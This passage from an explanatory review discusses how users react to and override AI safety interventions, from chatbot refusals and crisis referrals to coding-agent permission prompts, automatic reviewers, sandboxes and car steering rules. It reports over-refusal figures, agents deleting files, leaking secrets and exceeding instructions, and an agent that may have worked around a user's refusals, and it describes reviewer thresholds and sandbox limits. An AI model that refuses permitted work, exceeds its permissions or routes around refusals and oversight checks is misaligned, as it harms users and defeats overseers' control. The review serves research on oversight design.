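People with a strong dislike of uncertainty were an exception, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They also distinguished less sharply between correct and false answers, so they may be among the people who most need refusals.

Broader refusals can make a chatbot less useful by blocking questions it should answer, an effect this experiment did not measure. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors when it answered, but wrongly refused about 57% of the questions that had an answer.

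### Partial answers and the user's motives

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on chatbot refusals meant to prevent harm. Each of 480 people put two questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 rated replies. The participants played roles. Before the question "How do vaccines work?", for example, a participant might read that they were a medical student, or that they were writing a speech to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful.

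For half of the participants, the chatbots answered fully when the motive was harmless and held back when it was harmful, and for the other half they did the reverse. A chatbot could hold back by refusing without a reason, refusing with a reason, redirecting to a safer topic or answering partially. When it answered partially, it gave general information without usable details and did not disclose the omission.

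The table shows how far each reply moved people's ratings from those for a full answer, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

On all three measures, a partial answer worsened participants' ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving a reason for refusing also helped, but far less than giving some information on the subject. The motive assigned to participants explained almost none of the variation in their ratings.

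Zheng and colleagues also report that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their statistics do not support this. The regression estimates separate effects for the motive, the type of reply and whether the two matched. But in this design, anyone who knows the motive and the type of reply already knows whether they matched. No regression can separate effects that overlap completely, so the coefficients are arbitrary when taken one at a time. Added together for each combination, they give approximate average ratings that avoid the problem:

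| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

When the chatbot refused, participants with a harmless motive were more dissatisfied than those with a harmful one, which makes sense because they had given it no reason to refuse. They also gained the most from a partial answer. However, someone who only pretends to have a harmful plan loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, so a person with a real plan might react much more strongly. The researchers could not check how seriously participants took their roles.

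The experiment provides little evidence about whether partial answers are safe. The questions were ordinary, such as what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content, so even a full answer to a person with a bad motive revealed nothing dangerous. With a question about poisons or explosives, even general information might be dangerous, or a developer might have to remove so much that the partial answer was as useless as a refusal.

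Partial answers of this kind also hide the intervention, because nothing in them shows that information was left out. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that came with a reason. A user who doesn't notice the gap can't object to it or look elsewhere. For example, someone who asks about the warning signs of an overdose and gets a vague reply could believe that they know enough. Partial answers that stated what they omitted would avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues did not test any, and participants might have rated them lower.

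### Ratings and what people do next

Ratings of a refusal don't show whether users would override it. A user can give a refusal the lowest score and still accept it, or find it reasonable and then ask another chatbot the same question. Neither experiment let participants reword a question, argue or go to a different service. Zheng and colleagues' question about using the chatbot again comes closest to measuring overrides, but it measures only intention, and participants had only just encountered the chatbot.

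People's ratings can weaken an intervention even if no one overrides it, because developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. Nahar and colleagues warn that if people prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, this training may teach a chatbot to guess. However, Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score replies, five of them built for use in training, and found that the scores did not simply follow users' tastes. The models often ranked partial answers last, and several ranked direct refusals first when users had harmful motives.

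Researchers would need logs of real conversations to count overrides, including how often people reword a question, leave or change provider after a refusal. None of the studies discussed here used such logs. A provider's own logs would include reworded questions, but a user could be rewording to get around the refusal or to add a clarification that removes the reason for it. The logs would also record when a conversation stopped, but not whether the user had accepted the refusal, given up in annoyance or opened a competitor's chatbot. Someone would also have to judge which refusals were justified, as with hospital alerts.

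Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* that users escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, a pattern they call refusal looping. This is plausible, but a language model played each user, following instructions to begin hesitantly, grow angry, challenge the chatbot and finish weary or detached. Because the anger was scripted, the study can't show that refusals make people angry or drive them away.

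The simulation is better evidence of how a user's anger affects the chatbot's behaviour than of the reverse. Deng and colleagues ran 2,980 conversations, half with the scripted escalation and half without. With escalation, the share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for a small Llama 3 model. Breakdowns included repeated refusals, contradictory advice and too much agreement with the user. If newer chatbots behave the same way, angry users may get worse replies, which could make them angrier, though only an experiment with people could test whether this happens.

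### Referrals that users decline

When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, they may be in real danger, but many people will turn down a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each of 2,550 conversations, held in September 2026, the user, again scripted, disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined every referral up to ten times, then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

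Every conversation contained a referral to outside help, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. For eight of the 17 chatbots, a one-sentence refusal was enough to override the referral in at least half of conversations.

Counting referrals alone would give a poor picture of how a chatbot responds to someone at risk, because persisting with referrals was different from paying attention to the danger. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna kept referring the user through an average of about eight refusals and asked about safety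 in 91% of its replies after the change of subject.

About half of the conversations contained a new referral after the user had changed the subject. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also started again after the pilot had countered it, but it was responding to a false sensor reading, whereas a user who changes the subject may well still be in danger. The odds of a renewed referral were ten times as high if the user had expressed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. Before the change of subject, the same difference added only 1.26 refusals on average.

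A person who declines help may have a reason that a better referral could address, such as the cost of treatment or a dislike of phone calls. Nepal and colleagues point to training courses that teach ordinary people to persuade someone in a crisis to accept help, partly by working through such obstacles. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies in which they urged the user to seek help.

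The chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation between persistence in referring and such replies was −0.80). This could lead a user to rely on the chatbot instead of a person. But several of the 17 chatbots came from the same company, so they are not all independent cases.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot persisted less than the older one, and in the two OpenAI pairs persistence fell by about half. The study can't show why. It also doesn't show that the newer versions are less safe, because nobody has tested how much persistence leads people to seek help. Repeating a crisis number ten times might persuade a real person or might make them close the window, but the study used scripted messages that continued regardless. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models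 directly, without the instructions and safety layers that a company may add to its own app.

### Conversations that end abruptly

When a chatbot ends a conversation, the user can no longer argue with it. There is little evidence about how people react to this. Ni and Yang (2025) propose in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a sudden cutoff can itself cause harm, but they present this as a viewpoint and don't test it with data. Their main illustration is one anonymous social media post by a distressed user whose conversation had triggered a safety warning.

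Ni and Yang describe a person in distress who confides in a chatbot and comes to feel safe with it. When a safety rule takes effect, a stock disclaimer replaces the warm replies. They argue that the person experiences this as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, and becomes less willing to seek help from anyone. They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. Ni and Yang acknowledge that a chatbot is not a therapist and has no professional accountability, but argue that a user can feel a similar loss.

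Even if the effect is uncommon, it could matter because so many people use chatbots. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. That would be about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users it had in July 2025. But people whose conversations set off a safety warning are often already in distress, so distress afterwards doesn't show that the cutoff caused it.

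Ni and Yang propose a gradual ending instead. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the person's feelings, state in plain words which rule applies, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step. Some of their sample wording invites the user to come back and continue with the chatbot. This fits poorly with the crisis training that Nepal and colleagues recommend, which aims to connect the person with human help so that they do not depend on whoever they first confided in. A randomised comparison of abrupt and gradual endings could show whether gradual endings reduce distress but make people less likely to contact human help.

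### Transfers to a stricter model

A transfer lets the conversation continue but changes which model replies. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon transfer some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

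By the end of the month, users had noticed ChatGPT switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, and said OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary, the system decided message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress described in the original announcement. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*, users could not turn the switching off.

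Each transfer was therefore brief, but the system could repeat it, it applied to a broad range of topics, and the user could not turn it off. As with decoupled steering, the user's input had no effect during a transfer, because the system transferred the message regardless of which model the user had chosen.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. One user, lex-au, claimed in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that ChatGPT was silently passing prompts to an undocumented safety model. The technical claims are unverified, but the analysis shows that some people responded by investigating the system, which a count of overrides would miss.

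None of these accounts gives the share of users who objected. OpenAI's announcement and Turley's statement also don't give the share of transfers prompted by real distress, so it's unclear how often users were right to resist. If the system often reacted to harmless emotional conversations, some users may have learned to keep their feelings to themselves, which would make it harder for a chatbot to detect when they were in danger.

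### The protest over GPT-4o

Part of the anger had started in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. That was a product change, not a safety intervention, but it shows how some people react when a company replaces a model they have chosen. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

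About 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice demanded rights, consent or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of the other posts. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such clear pattern. These results fit reactance, because the people who described the change as coercion were asking for their freedom back as well as for the old model. But 31 posts are very few, and all 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a protest.

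If the way a company imposes a transfer matters as much as the new model, the company could tell users about each transfer and let them reverse it when the signs of distress are mild, but keep it mandatory when the signs are acute. In the LAVIA trial, letting drivers turn off a speed limiter hardly reduced its benefit. However, drivers are not a close parallel to people in distress, and there is no comparable test with chatbot transfers.

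The protest led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an option within days. Lai found few accounts of people moving to another provider and suggests that many saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT, so leaving would not have brought it back. Posts under the hashtag may also underrepresent people who had settled on another chatbot, since they had little reason to campaign for the old one.

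## Coding agents that stop and ask

A developer can override a coding agent's permission prompt with one keypress, whereas a user who wants to get past a chatbot's refusal has to reword the question or go elsewhere. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent proposes a command that would delete a folder of old results. The software around the AI model displays the command and waits for the developer's decision. If the developer approves, the command runs with the developer's access to the machine. If not, the agent has to try something else or give up.

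In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or access the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A learned model proposes the commands, but fixed rules largely decide when to pause.

When a coding agent pauses to ask before running a command, the pause is a safety intervention, and approving the command overrides it. Most pauses are false activations, because most commands are harmless. A mistaken pause delays the developer by only a few seconds and is far less harmful than a mistaken swerve, but a developer may face dozens or hundreds of mistaken pauses in a day.

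### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%.

Neither figure measures how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern a dangerous command. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only those 10 approves 99%. A developer who refuses 30 at random approves 97%, including nearly all the dangerous ones. The careful developer has the higher approval rate, so frequent overrides can reflect good judgement, as they mostly did with the medication alerts in Seoul.

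Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and points out that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users are clearly willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. A test of how carefully people review commands has to include some that the researchers know to be dangerous.

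### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a learned model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to calculate the other two cells in this table.

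| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Careless testers may also account for part of the decline. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so these testers may have been more likely to reach 50 before the dangerous command appeared. Anthropic does not say how it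 chose when the command would appear.

The company was evaluating its own product, and it published the results in an announcement that made automatic review the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, but the announcement gives no figure for how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

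Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. It rated 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The sessions were people's own work, but users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different or riskier tasks.

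### How carefully developers say they read

Many developers admit to approving permission requests without much attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

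About 77% of them looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Being selective is a sensible way to save effort as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but people can stop doing it under time pressure. One interviewee described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that people underreport their carelessness. The share who said they read carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who blocked the dangerous command. The two groups differ too much to compare directly, and a person can also read a command carefully and fail to see what it will do.

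Awareness of the risks may not help much either. In another survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 147 of 201 respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they did not report approving actions more carefully than the other respondents. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, which would hide any benefit of knowing the risks.

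In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote also often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of them may regard code review as the real safeguard. Code review can catch a bad edit before release, but it happens too late to stop a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger.

### Switching the prompts off

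A developer who tires of permission prompts can turn them off. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Clicking "don't ask again" can stop prompts for just one narrow kind of command, while the bypass mode removes the chance to refuse anything in advance. A developer who chooses the bypass because of a few needless prompts is overcorrecting.

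Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files for their paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports covered 13 products and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 and then reviewed its labels.

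Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was permanent. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request did not tell the user enough to decide. Some reports involved both.

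The 80 reports amount to 28% of the total, but they don't show how much more dangerous it is to switch the prompts off, because the share of sessions that ran without them is unknown. If that share was about 25% across all 13 products, as in Anthropic's later figure for Claude Code, 28% would be close to what one would expect if prompts protected nobody. People may also be more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a minor one. Zhong and colleagues found that faults in the model contributed to 168 reports and faults in the software around it to 218.

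Some users who stop approving each action watch the agent instead. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that experienced users interrupted more often.

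Watching an agent and interrupting it when something goes wrong may be a better use of a developer's attention than answering a hundred routine questions. This works when the agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, because the developer has time to step in. But a deletion can finish before anyone reacts, so a developer who relies on interruptions also needs backups or some other protection.

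### Fewer prompts, sandboxes and undo

Developers of coding agents have tried to reduce the number of decisions users must make without letting the agent act unchecked. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted the methods used in 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen systems asked users to approve actions, 16 let them limit the agent's scope and 14 let them write rules. Wang and colleagues judge from the methods' designs, not from measurements, that no existing method combines strong protection with little effort for the user.

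The table compares the main ways to limit either the agent's actions or the number of times it asks.

| | Approval fatigue | Wrongly blocked work | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Less, if people stay attentive to the remaining prompts | Less waiting for approval | More if dangerous commands no longer trigger a prompt |
| Sandbox | Less inside the boundary, but requests to leave it can bring fatigue back | Tests and builds that need something outside | Damage inside the boundary |
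| Rules set in advance | Less only if the rules settle the decision | Useful actions under a "never" rule | Harmful actions under an "allow" rule |
| Automatic review | Less, because a model answers most requests | Few harmless actions in Anthropic's tests | Some dangerous actions still pass |

Results from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of how much fewer prompts could help. If a developer caught 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% after many prompts, a developer kept fresh by removing most prompts would catch more of them overall as long as at least 30% still triggered a prompt (0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29). But even if every dangerous command still triggered one, the fresh developer would miss about five in six.

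Clearer prompts might help users judge what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asked a user to approve a script with several commands to replace one word in a file. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that kind of edit, which would have let Codex edit other files in the same way without asking. A short command can be just as hard to judge if it runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether the user can undo the action, but neither study tested clearer prompts on people.

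A sandbox limits which files and network connections a command can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox blocked tests, builds or access to graphics processors that the task needed, and the agent then asked to run the command outside it. Repeated requests lead some users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also can't protect the files inside it, so an agent may still delete a project that it has permission to edit.

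People may relax too much in a sandbox. Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to requests when working in one, and 82% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for actions the sandbox contains, but it would be a mistake if the agent asked to leave the sandbox, because that is when the user's decision matters most.

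Another option is to let the agent act first and make its changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It prompts the user before the agent opens files outside the project, because leaking a secret can't be undone.

The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also destroyed or overwrote files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. It accepted the changes in the other 3, but the user could still restore the original files. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 decisions from the user with the system and 0.9 without it. Codex, using a sandbox, also needed 0.4.

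A program answered the prompts in the routine tasks, so the experiment measured how often users would have to make a decision but not how good their decisions would be. A tired developer might accept the final list of changes as quickly as a permission prompt. Still, "two source files deleted" is easier to judge than a command whose effects are hidden in a script.

### Rules that people set in advance

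Someone who decides before starting work that an agent may never delete files should not have to make that decision again when tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that many people don't make such firm rules. The analysis covered 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant, not a coding agent, as it handled email, travel and payments.

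The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of participants approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

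| | Approval of every action | Automatic review first | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, they blocked significantly fewer than the group that had to approve or block each action, but not significantly fewer than automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

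Broad categories explain part of this. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the participant had asked for. But every action that read private information went beyond the task, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. They could not know in advance that a "never" rule there would block nothing they had asked for.

It is less clear why people with their own rules approved more when prompted. They saw only the actions they had marked "ask", which could distort the comparison, but they had the highest approval rate of the three groups for each of the seven actions. They may have felt that setting rules had already made them safe. Yan could not test this, and participants in all groups felt similarly in control.

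Someone may be happy to have the lounge pass, so approving an unrequested action is not necessarily a mistake. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

The session lasted only about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, because that group was smaller than the others. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in the group.

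By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many rules were very broad. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which give the agent nearly the same freedom, at 43%. Yan's participants, by contrast, wrote rules before the first prompt and mostly chose to keep making decisions themselves. A developer who writes a rule to stop an interruption has a reason to make it broad enough to prevent that interruption from recurring.

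### Automatic review and the return to the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a trained model that reviews the agent's actions. Routine actions such as reading files skip review, and the model checks actions that could do more damage. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if nobody is there to answer.

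Anthropic's March tests show a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees. A slower second check of those blocks reduced the figure to 0.4%. But among 52 real actions in which Claude Code had dangerously exceeded its instructions, the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

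Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The reviewer would block about 8 of those and 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistaken. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, because it can often do the task another way. A human reviewer who refused the same 48 actions would cause about the same delay, but would have to answer thousands of prompts.

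The limit of 20 also makes scattered mistakes alone unlikely to bring the prompts back. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks. Three blocks in a row are more likely when the agent keeps trying something the reviewer classifies as dangerous, or when the reviewer keeps misclassifying a legitimate task. The user then has to work out which of these happened.

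In Yan's second group, the model sent people all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones, so they should have refused most of their prompts, judged by the assigned task. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who had to answer all 18 prompts. Filtering out routine questions did not make them noticeably more careful. They might have been more careful if the prompts had shown more clearly that a reviewer had found a problem, but the prompts described the actions in the same neutral way in every group. An 18-action session may also be too short for fatigue to develop, which would leave little for the filter to improve.

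One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals or had found another way to get the same result. Continuing after a refusal is often useful, for instance if the agent can finish the task without reading a confidential file. But a user who refuses one command may mean to forbid the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record that. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing only the command or the whole approach.

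Auto mode limits users' ability to approve some actions. Its reviewer should never let the agent send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This restriction is weaker than a clinical hard stop because nobody else has to agree, but getting around it takes more deliberate effort than pressing a key. Anthropic's figures don't cover how often users override the reviewer's blocks or whether they are right to.

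Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. For this to work, reviewers would need to give those actions much closer attention than most of Anthropic's testers gave to a single dangerous command.

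## Laws that require an override

Anthropic can decide how hard it should be to get around Claude Code's automatic reviewer. Carmakers have less freedom, because many countries approve a car only if the driver can override its automatic steering. The law gives drivers much stronger rights to override a machine than it gives chatbot users, but it also allows some cars to ignore a driver who is about to cause a crash.

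### How much force a driver may need

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets technical rules that the EU, Japan and many other countries use to approve new vehicles. An early version of its steering rules, *Regulation No 79* (2008), assumed that drivers could override steering assistance at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

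UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) added a requirement that drivers be able to override emergency steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The system may steer only when it detects a risk of collision, and it must alert the driver no later than the moment it starts. It must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It may cross a lane marking only to bring back a car that is already drifting or changing lanes. If there is no marking on one side, it may move the car at most 0.75 metres in that direction.

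On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, a force of 50 newtons produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. Hesse and colleagues' simulator system peaked at 9.9 newton-metres, and only 10 of 30 drivers stayed in their lane when it activated falsely. A system could therefore come close to meeting the 50-newton limit and still be too strong for many drivers to correct in time.

The limits on distance probably protect drivers better. In that experiment, the car left its lane after moving 0.85 metres sideways but needed 1.85 metres to clear the obstacle. Under the 2018 rules, it would have had to stop moving sideways at the lane marking, so it would have stayed in its lane during a false activation even if the driver had done nothing. But the system also could not have steered around the obstacle in a real emergency.

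Decoupled steering seems hard to reconcile with the 50-newton rule, because turning the steering wheel has no effect while it is decoupled, no matter how much force the driver uses. UNECE has amended Regulation 79 again since 2018, so the details may have changed.

The same force limit appears in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises. The original version requires that the driver be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. Speed control resumes after the driver accelerates harder than the system, but if the driver brakes harder than the system, it stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. This difference makes sense because a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that the system missed.

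Regulation 171 also requires the system's actions to remain controllable when it fails, taking into account how long a driver needs to react. While keeping a car in its lane, the system must normally limit sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², about the same as the moderate swerve on Britten and colleagues' test track.

### When a car may ignore its driver

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does all the driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. According to the introduction, the driver can always override the system, but the detailed rules allow exceptions.

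The law sets no limit in newtons on the steering force needed to override the system. The manufacturer chooses how hard and how long the driver has to steer, and must set this threshold high enough to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must also depend on signs of whether the driver is paying attention. For instance, a car might respond to a light pull from a driver who is watching the road but require a firmer one from a driver looking at a screen.

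The car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

Such an exception could have helped in Kuriyama and colleagues' experiment, where nearly as many drivers steered towards an occupied lane as towards an empty one. Regulation 157 would let an automated car ignore the drivers who steered towards the occupied lane, but not those who steered towards the empty one. A complete block on steering would have stopped both groups.

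However, the exception depends on what the car detects. If the car mistakenly detects a vehicle in the empty lane, it may prevent the driver from using the only way out.

| | Emergency steering (Regulation 79) | Supervised assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver | The driver, with continuous help | The system |
| Force needed to override the steering | At most 50 newtons | At most 50 newtons | Set by the manufacturer |
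| May the system ignore the driver's steering? | No exception for emergencies | No, the driver's input has priority | Yes, if it would cause an imminent collision |
| May the car cross a lane marking in an emergency? | Only to return to its lane | Covered by other rules | Yes, if this is at least as safe as braking |

The differences largely depend on who is responsible for driving. Regulation 171 leaves the driver responsible for the car, so it would be unfair to take away the driver's control. In a car with automated lane keeping, the system drives, and the driver may not have been watching the road before grabbing the wheel.

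### Switching a safety system off

The EU's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, has required emergency braking, emergency lane keeping and intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. It has separate rules for cancelling a single intervention and for switching a system off.

EU law requires that drivers be able to override emergency braking and lane keeping while these systems are acting. Drivers may also switch the systems off, but only one at a time and through a sequence of actions. Both systems and speed assistance come back on the next time the car starts. Speed assistance must also let drivers go faster than the speed it recommends, even if that means breaking the speed limit.

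US rules are stricter about emergency braking. NHTSA's 2024 standard bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch the braking off, except in law enforcement vehicles. The standard allows a control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, to disable the braking as a side effect. Carmakers do not have to comply until September 2029, and as of late 2026 NHTSA could still change the requirement.

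When NHTSA issued the standard, no federal rule required lane keeping or speed assistance in ordinary cars, so manufacturers could decide whether and how drivers could switch these systems off.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

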